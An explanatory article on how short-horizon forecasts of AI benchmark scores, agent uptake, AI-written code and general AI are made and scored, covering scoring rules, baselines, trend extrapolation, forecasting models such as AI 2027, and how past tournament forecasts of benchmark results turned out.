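# How reliable are short-horizon forecasts of AI capability, agent uptake and AI-written code?

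## What is a short-horizon forecast of AI, and how is it scored?

A short-horizon forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction about AI systems or their use that can be checked within about three years of being made. An example from October 2026 would be "An AI system will score above 90% on this mathematics test by the end of 2027". The limit is set at three years so that people can check the forecast while it still matters who was right. They mostly can't do that with longer-range forecasts, such as "Machines will do most human jobs by 2045". In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that when forecasting human extinction and similar disasters, feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

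Even near-term questions can be slow to resolve. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people 172 questions. Some were subject experts and some were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments). Three years later, 38 of the questions had a known outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

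### What people forecast

Most short-horizon forecasts of AI concern one of four things: how well systems will do on tests, how widely people will use autonomous agents, what share of new code AI will write, and when general AI will arrive. Autonomous agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little human intervention. General AI means roughly a system that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work.

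Test scores are the easiest to check, because a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring procedure, and everyone can look up the same published result. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a preprint, attaches seven labels to each result: the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing budget for answering, the judge, and the date. Changing the set-up, budget or judge can change the score even when the model stays the same. The preprint also compares two versions of a measurement by METR, a research organisation that measures AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. Seven systems have results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the line through those results has a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so two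 systems that differed by a factor of 2 on the old version differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Seven systems is a very small sample, but anyone forecasting task length in hours clearly has to say which version they mean.

Forecasters of agent uptake must first decide what counts as an agent and what counts as using one, including whether a firm with a single pilot project qualifies. The share of code that AI writes depends on whether it is measured in lines, characters or commits (saved changes to a code base), and on whether the total is one company's new code or everybody's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the hardest to define, and *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasting projects, gives it as an example of a term with too many meanings. The organisers of the 2022 tournament avoided defining it by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would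 affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That question can be resolved, but the answer depends partly on Bostrom's own judgement.

These differences reflect the time between a capability's arrival and its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. It separates three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it begins to have measurable effects on society. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the gaps may be much shorter for software. But a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be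 right, and a correct benchmark forecast does not establish whether a forecast of uptake is correct.

### Forecasts, targets, scenarios and sales claims

A forecast states how likely an outcome is, or which outcome someone expects. Much of what passes for AI forecasting is something else.

A company that announces a product for next spring has set a target, which it will spend money to meet. Its managers may reasonably choose a date they think they have a one-in-three chance of meeting, since people work less hard toward an easy date. Missing that date is evidence about the plan, but poor evidence about the managers' judgment of the odds, because they never stated any.

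A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold, which people write to think through what they would do. The whole story nearly always has a low probability. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, all five come true about 33% of the time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to plan their responses, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. That is a sensible use of a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is accurate. To grade a scenario, a reader has to pick out the dated steps and treat each as a separate question.

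A sales claim benefits the speaker if customers, investors or recruits believe it, whether or not the thing happens. Such claims may be true, and the people who make them often know things that outsiders don't. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the professional superforecaster Dan Mayland describes having to decide how seriously to take one. The institute had asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. At the beginning of 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that the company might be a year and a half away from doing so. Mayland calls that statement the biggest single factor in his answer, which was 40% for 2030. The median expert and the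 median superforecaster both gave about 20%, though Mayland had expected them to put more weight on what Hassabis said.

### What resolution criteria must fix

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that determine which outcomes make a forecast true or false. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people submit probabilities, likens them to a legal contract. For example, the hypothetical question "Will an AI system score at least 90% on benchmark B by 31 December 2027?" would need criteria that specify the edition of B, the number of attempts, the tools and the budget. The criteria would also have to say whether a company's own announcement is an acceptable source or an outside body must run the test. Finally, they would have to say whether the deadline applies to finishing the model, testing it or publishing the result, since a company may do these in December, January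 and March respectively.

The next step is to plan for doubtful cases. The owner of the benchmark might withdraw it, or find errors in a tenth of the problems. A system might pass the threshold inside a laboratory but never be released to the public. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to foresee such cases and to name a fallback in case the data source disappears. It also borrows a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly could tell you if the criteria were met. "Will AI agents become mainstream?" fails this test because it doesn't define "mainstream".

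Details of this kind can almost settle a forecast on their own. Mayland read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute and found that it accepts a solution only after it has been published for at least two years. To meet the panel's 2027 deadline, someone would have had to publish the solution before the end of 2025. He put 2% on the 2027 deadline, and how good AI is at mathematics had very little to do with that figure. Another question asked about the share of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars. He checked whether the engineering body that defines the grades of automation was likely to redefine them. He also noticed that the starting figure of 0.27% covered only Waymo, whose competitors might report their trips less openly.

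Even carefully written questions sometimes can't be scored. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled if events overturn an assumption behind the question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) puts the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

### Scoring a probability

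Once the answer is in, the usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. Write *p* for the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2$$

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. As a loss, where lower is better, and in bits:

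$$\text{Log loss} = -\left[\,y\log_2 p + (1-y)\log_2(1-p)\,\right]$$

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, traces the Brier score to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic score to Good in 1952.

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20% that some system will pass a benchmark threshold by the end of next year.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Log loss, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log loss, if it doesn't |
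|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.15 bits | 0.81 | 3.32 bits |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.74 bits | 0.36 | 1.32 bits |
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.32 bits | 0.04 | 0.32 bits |

(Conventions differ. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score with the natural logarithm and no minus sign, so that the best possible score is zero, everything else is negative, and the three forecasts of an event that happens come out at about −0.11, −0.51 and −1.61.)

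The Brier score and log loss treat confident errors differently. If someone gives 1% to an event that then happens, their Brier score is 0.98; at 0.1% it is 0.998, barely worse. Log loss rises from 6.6 bits to about 10, and at 0% it is infinite. Which treatment is better depends on the use. For a planner deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely event, 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts, and log loss separates them much more than the Brier score does. But under log loss, one mistake or one wrongly resolved question can dominate a long record.

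Under both scoring rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1−*q*) + (*p*−*q*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Counting how often someone was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

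Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often she is right. If she is well calibrated at 70%, about 70% of the events she gave that probability happened. Calibration is useful to know, but it isn't enough to judge a forecaster by. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration looks much worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is plainly more useful. She also gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

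### How little one outcome shows

Bosse and colleagues note that each question supplies a single draw from the distribution that the forecaster was trying to describe, so the table doesn't show that the forecaster who gave 90% is the best of the three. She may give 90% to every question. The one who gave 20% may have been exactly right about the odds, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

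It can take hundreds of questions to tell a better forecaster from a slightly worse one. If every event in a series has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%, the worse forecaster still has a 30% chance of scoring better on any single question. The better one leads by an average of 0.01 Brier points per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. The 2022 tournament had 38 outcomes across all its subjects.

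The questions also have to be independent, but in AI they seldom are. One strong model can settle questions about four mathematics tests at once, and a forecaster who expected that model to be strong is then right four times for one reason. If the scores on *n* questions all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the questions carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n*−1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions carry less information than two independent ones. The measurements behind the forecasts can also share a source. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 come from one METR programme.

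Forecasting contests can also reward overconfidence when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who wants to win should pick a side on the one big uncertainty and answer every question as if it were settled. Suppose ten questions all depend on one event with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% on each and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one outcome as certain scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but half the time the gambler beats every honest entrant. First place on a leaderboard after one eventful year may therefore reflect a lucky gamble.

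### Baselines

A Brier score of 0.13 can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with what a simple method would have scored on the same questions. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One who always answers with the correct base rate *b*, the frequency with which such events happen, scores *b*(1−*b*) on average, so a forecaster can score 0.0475 on events with a 5% base rate without knowing anything else about them.

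Bosse and colleagues had language models forecast 1,499 questions about current affairs. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134, which is 46% less error than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by giving every question a 50% chance. But only about 29% of the questions resolved "yes", which is close to the usual rate on Metaculus, and a forecaster who knew only that rate would have scored about 0.21. Gemini's error was 35% lower than that, which is a fairer measure of its improvement.

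For quantities that change over time, two other baselines are standard. The no-change baseline predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, and trend extrapolation fits a curve to past data and extends it. Both are harder to beat than they sound. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either one over the 38 resolved questions, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Scores on AI benchmarks change quickly, so the no-change baseline is very easy to beat there and trend extrapolation is the baseline that matters.

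### Medians, intervals and "may happen"

Many AI forecasts are a number or a date instead of a probability. A median forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. Over many questions, outcomes should land above the median about half the time. On a single question, the natural grade is the size of the miss, which can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the choice affects how forecasters compare. For the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2027, Mayland's median was 2.2% and the median expert's was 7.3%. If the figure turns out to be 4%, Mayland will have missed by 1.8 percentage points and the expert by 3.3, nearly twice as much. Measured as a ratio, both will be off by a factor of about 1.8. The ratio is usually the better measure for anything that grows by doubling, but graders should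 choose the measure before the answer is known.

An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster expects to hold the truth with 80% probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that did. With lower ends *l*, upper ends *u* and outcomes *y* over *n* questions:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the outcome lies inside the interval and 0 if it lies outside. Coverage well below 80% suggests overconfidence, though ten intervals prove little: a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see six or fewer hits about 12% of the time. Coverage is also easy to game. Anyone can predict that four benchmark scores will fall between 0% and 100% and a fifth below zero, and collect exactly 80%. The interval score closes that loophole by adding the width of the range to a penalty for misses, which for an 80% interval is ten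 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside. If the outcome is 75, a forecast of 50 to 70 costs 20 + 50 = 70 points, and the more cautious 40 to 80 costs 40.

Taken literally, a statement like the one by Hassabis, that something *might* be a year and a half away, is consistent with any outcome, because "might" is compatible with every probability above zero. If "might" covers anything from 5% to 50%, the Brier score lies between 0.25 and 0.90 if the event happens on time and between 0.0025 and 0.25 if it doesn't, so the speaker risks little if the event fails to happen and can claim little credit if it does. A speaker who makes many such statements can be graded on how often they come true, provided that somebody recorded all of them at the time. Without that record, the only way to grade the speaker is to ask for a numerical probability.

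## How are these forecasts made?

Forecasters of AI either extend a trend or rely on somebody's judgement, and the more elaborate methods mix the two.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation starts from dated measurements and assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. The forecaster chooses where the data starts, what scale to plot it on and what curve to fit, so two people with the same data can make very different forecasts.

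The start date matters because the rate of progress changes. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A straight line fitted to all four years is about a quarter less steep than one fitted to the last two. Starting in 2024 gives the recent rate, but from half as much data. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anyone choosing a start date is therefore also guessing whether those models gave progress a single boost or a lasting increase in speed.

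Forecasters can at least check how much their choice of curve and data preparation affects their conclusions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits eight different curves to each dataset, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and others, and a line that may bend once. It also varies how a list of releases is turned into a series, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held across four ways of doing this.

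### Why benchmark scores go on the log-odds scale

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 20% in six months. A straight line adds 15 points every six months, which gives 35% after six more months and 50% after twelve. It also gives 110% after three years, which is impossible. An exponential curve passes 100% even sooner. Because the score quadrupled in six months, the curve gives 80% after six more months and 320% after twelve.

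The usual remedy is to extend the log-odds of the score. If a system solves a fraction *s* of the problems, its odds are *s*/(1−*s*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

$$\operatorname{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the odds grew by a factor of 4.75 in six months. Extending this trend as a straight line on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds by 4.75 every six months. The odds reach 1.19 after six more months, which is a score of about 54%, and 5.64 after twelve, which is about 85%. After eighteen months the score is about 96%. Plotted as percentages, the scores follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, climbs fastest at 50% and never reaches 100%.

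Scores should follow an S-curve if most of a benchmark's problems are of medium difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard. A steadily improving model will then solve only a few more problems at first, then many more, then few again. The S-curve also fits some real data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares two curves for the best scores at each level of training compute on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of very hard science questions. The S-curve was much the same as a more flexible curve that could have taken other shapes.

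But a logistic forecast from low scores can change a lot with small changes in those scores. If the benchmark has 100 problems and the first system had solved seven instead of five, the twelve-month forecast would be 73% instead of 85%. If it had solved three, the forecast would be 94%. The forecast also depends on the highest possible score. If a tenth of the problems have wrong answer keys, so that no system can score above 90%, the original data give a forecast of 78%.

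Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six versions of the method. Two go directly from a model's release date or training compute to its benchmark score with a logistic curve. The other four first draw a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of ability, and then a logistic curve from that measure to the score. One general measure is a statistical summary of scores on several other benchmarks. The other is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The researchers fitted each version to the older models in a set of 38 and used it to predict the best scores among the newer ones. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

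| General measure used | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates gave more accurate forecasts than compute in both two-step versions. This is useful because companies publish release dates but mostly no longer publish compute. However, few models are the best of their time, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or two ahead would be.

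For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 66% of Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions. For agents with a simple set-up, they predicted 54% and 55%. The set-up already made a large difference with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own simple agent and 62% in the best public one. They warned that the forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them mostly to models from before reasoning training. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best scores by the end of 2025 were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about 6 points below the forecast, and 82% on Cybench, 16 points above it.

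### Scales without a ceiling

Once a benchmark is nearly saturated, a logistic curve can only predict that the score will be close to 100%. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fitting a statistical model that places AI systems on a common scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a model, which Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index. Forecasters can also measure AI against something outside the tests, as METR does with its time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls this METR's key idea. Because each point on METR's chart is itself an estimate, the paper also recalculates the horizons with different statistical models.

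These scales do not show when growth will slow down, and past data may not show it either. METR fitted an exponential curve to its time horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in the same data and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They also built a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. Its projections stay close to METR's until July 2026 and then level off.

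The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the few longest horizons the most weight, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm, which weights every doubling equally.

A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so the simple S-curve implied that horizons would never go much above twice their June 2025 level. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the speakers put the latest horizon at about 14 hours, up from roughly 2 hours a year earlier. The simple curve therefore failed within about a year. Ge and colleagues had said that they were showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

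### Expert and superforecaster judgement

Many questions have no long data series, so forecasters have to use judgement. The common advice is to start with a reference class, a set of similar cases, and see how often the event happened or how fast the quantity grew. Forecasters then adjust that estimate up or down using the inside view, which considers the causes at work in the particular case.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland did this for self-driving cars in his walk-through for the Forecasting Research Institute. He looked at how other technologies had spread, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off, and judged that self-driving taxis were at the start of the fast stage. From Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis, he estimated that their share of American ride-hailing trips would double every year. Starting from 0.27% at the end of 2024, that gives his forecasts of 2.2% for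 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which is what tripling every year would give. Assuming the share triples rather than doubles each year therefore makes the 2027 forecast more than three times as high.

Mayland thinks his figure is lower because he gave more weight to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. He then ran a pre-mortem, which means imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why. The forecast would be too low if regulators were lenient and Elon Musk could switch a large number of existing cars to self-driving taxi service. It would be too high if an accident led to a backlash. One year without growth would cut the 2030 figure to about 8.6%.

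The hardest part is often choosing the reference class. Mathematicians have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since the prize began in 2000. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of another in the next five years is about 18%. Mayland objects that the problems are much older than the prize. For example, the Navier–Stokes equation dates from 1822, and he puts the average age at roughly 100 years. That makes one solution in about 700 problem-years, and with six problems left, the chance over five years falls to about 4%. His forecast of 40% by 2030 was far above both, so nearly all of it came from the inside view, which consisted of the Hassabis statement and his expectation that AI would keep improving.

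Judgement also depends on having the facts right. Epoch AI read the explanations that some of the 421 participants gave in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Some started from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified when a newer model had already reached 71.7%, because the survey's reference figures were out of date when it opened. Others, apparently without checking, predicted scores on a machine-learning benchmark above the maximum implied by the survey's own figures.

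### Medians, platforms and markets

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take the median, because one extreme answer has little effect on it. If five people forecast 2%, 2%, 3%, 7% and 60%, the mean is about 15% but the median is 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, reports medians partly for this reason.

A median works well when people err in different directions. It does not help when they all rely on the same mistaken source, or when they read the question differently. Mayland says that a badly defined question can leave 100 people forecasting 100 different things. Medians can also be too cautious. Suppose two people start from even odds and each find separate evidence that moves them to 70%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence should forecast about 84%, but the median is still 70%.

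Who is in the group also matters. The AI Digest recruited its participants mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. In that survey, people with shorter and longer timelines were about equally accurate. The wording of a question can matter even more. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for general AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

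Some surveys ask conditional questions. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Conditional questions help show what a piece of evidence would mean to different people, but nobody can score the answers if the condition never comes true.

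Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus keep a question open for months or years, let people change their answers, and publish a combined forecast that gives more weight to recent answers, so it responds quickly to news. But participants can see the combined forecast, and if many of them copy it, a thousand answers may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%, and anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy. The method needs enough traders willing to correct a wrong price. It also works less well for distant dates, since a buyer's money is tied up until the question resolves. At 5% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in three years is worth 86 cents today. Manifold, a popular site for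 questions about AI, uses play money, so its traders compete mostly for reputation.

### Models that combine several indicators

When no single trend leads to the event in question, forecasters can build a model that connects several. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, models when AI will reach what it calls the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which AI could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The model also covers two further stages, one in which AI catches up with the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and another in which AI systems improve themselves without needing human researchers.

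The original version extends METR's time horizons until they reach a length that the user considers sufficient for an Automated Coder. It extends them by effective compute rather than by calendar date. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. The trend can therefore slow down if money, chips or energy run short, and speed up if AI helps with research. The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results is the forecast.

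Its most delicate assumption concerns the shape of the curve. Lifland, who helped to build the model, argues in the AXRP interview that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so each doubling must eventually come faster than the last. If the first doubling takes a time *d*, and each one after it takes a fraction *r* of the time before, all the doublings together take

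$$d + dr + dr^2 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years with *r* = 0.9 and after fifty years with *r* = 0.99. The two curves are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings, so past data is little help in choosing between them. Lifland says he chose *r* mainly from his intuition about how much harder it is to get from one task length to the next, with some weight on fitting past data.

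Partly because of this problem, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds two other ways to estimate when the milestone will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which the group fits as an exponential function of Epoch AI's index. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers compared with having no AI. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is the uplift today, *U*\* the uplift at the milestone and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

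$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, uses an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone, which puts the milestone about 21 months away. But today's uplift is not well known. A METR study found at most 1.2, which METR believes is too low because of who took part, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, the milestone is 33 months away if today's uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4.

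The group combines the three methods in a weighted mixture. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the update says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Agreement among three separate teams would be much stronger evidence.

A model can also be wrong in its structure. The 2025 version of the forecast assumed that software would improve twice as fast if AI made researchers twice as productive, which ignored that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. When the group rebuilt the model, mainly to treat research automation better, its median for full coding automation became 3 to 5 years later, a larger change than all the new evidence had produced. Lifland still adds time to the model's estimate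 to allow for undiscovered errors. In December 2025 he moved his median for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly for this reason and because data might run short.

The group now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a milestone comes late because a government slowed development, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong.

### Writing a scenario and measuring the pace

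AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a method in which the forecaster writes a detailed, dated scenario and later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and shifts the remaining dates to match.

A good scenario for this purpose includes some events that are unlikely in any given month. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story made up of the most likely event for each month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52%. Lifland says that AI 2027 tried to be as plausible as it could at that level of detail, and he now thinks it should perhaps have included more strange events.

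The pace is the progress made divided by the progress predicted for the same period. Suppose that in a scenario a quantity doubles from 10 to 20 in a year, but in reality it reaches only 15. On an ordinary scale, that is half the predicted increase, so the pace is 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, the pace is 0.58.

In AI 2027, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up the year 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. The group behind the forecast graded its predictions in early 2026 and put overall progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. Dividing by 0.65 moves the step to 32 to 49 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. The median of the individual predictions is 84%, which would have the step begin around May 2027. The median is higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing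 power, which was mostly on schedule. The group prefers the lower figure because it considers computing power a less central sign of progress.

The method assumes that events will keep the same order and that the pace will stay the same. The group doubts the second assumption, and when it allows for slower growth in computing and staff, its range moves to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The order can also be wrong. In AI 2027, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but as far as the group knows, this hasn't happened. A pace can't be calculated for an event like that, so someone has to judge whether it is late or the scenario is wrong, and the answer affects how reliable the remaining dates are.

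### Forecasts by people who control the outcome

When a laboratory announces a date for its next system, its managers know how training is going, and they can work towards the date and choose what to release under the announced name. An on-time release is therefore good evidence that the laboratory can keep to its own schedule, but much weaker evidence that its leaders can predict things they don't control, such as what customers will do.

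Outsiders' forecasts also reflect what they expect companies to work on and report, as well as what they expect AI to be able to do. Epoch AI notes that many laboratories optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, and several people in the AI Digest survey predicted higher scores for that reason. Many of them also expected companies to avoid publishing strong results on Cybench, which would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

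How far an announcement should change an outsider's mind depends on how often the company would make it if it weren't true:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{announcement} \mid \text{on track})}{P(\text{announcement} \mid \text{not on track})}$$

Suppose an outsider thinks a system has a 20% chance of arriving this year, and the company would announce it 90% of the time if it were on track. If the company would also announce it 45% of the time when it wasn't on track, an announcement should raise the outsider's estimate to 33%. If the company would do so only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 69%. The company's past announcements are the best guide to which case applies.

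Inside knowledge helps less when a company predicts something well beyond what it has built. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses Anthropic's official prediction of AI so capable that the company calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would need research results that Anthropic can't schedule the way it can schedule its next model. The author, who works at an AI safety organisation, considers the prediction very unlikely to come true, although he thinks AI at least this powerful is more likely than not within ten years.

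## How well have forecasters predicted benchmark scores?

One of the longest records of short-horizon AI forecasts is for benchmark scores, and it begins with a large error. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in*, he focuses on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The best system when the forecasts were commissioned solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters expected about 52% by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt because he had thought the problems would stay hard for longer.

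Even so, the forecasts were far too low. Sarma and colleagues report that the actual scores were at the extreme upper end of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the best MATH score before 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 95%, and the actual best score was 94.8%. However, people could revise their forecasts until the question closed, and by then the leading scores were presumably public. The close match is therefore very little evidence of how well the same crowd could forecast a year or two ahead.

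### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test, because its participants had to stop revising their forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

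Four of the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 concerned AI's performance on tests. Besides MATH and MMLU there was QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, although none of them solved the last and usually hardest problem, as the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra mentions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The Forecasting Research Institute worked out what probability each group had given to the results that AI actually achieved:

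| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Suppose the superforecasters' 9.7% and the experts' 24.6% are the average chances they gave of AI doing at least as well as it did. A well-calibrated forecaster would give some such results 90% and others 10%, averaging about 50%. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But the same few models tend to do well on all of these tests, so the results aren't independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The superforecasters therefore very probably misjudged the pace of AI, while the experts may have been somewhat unlucky.

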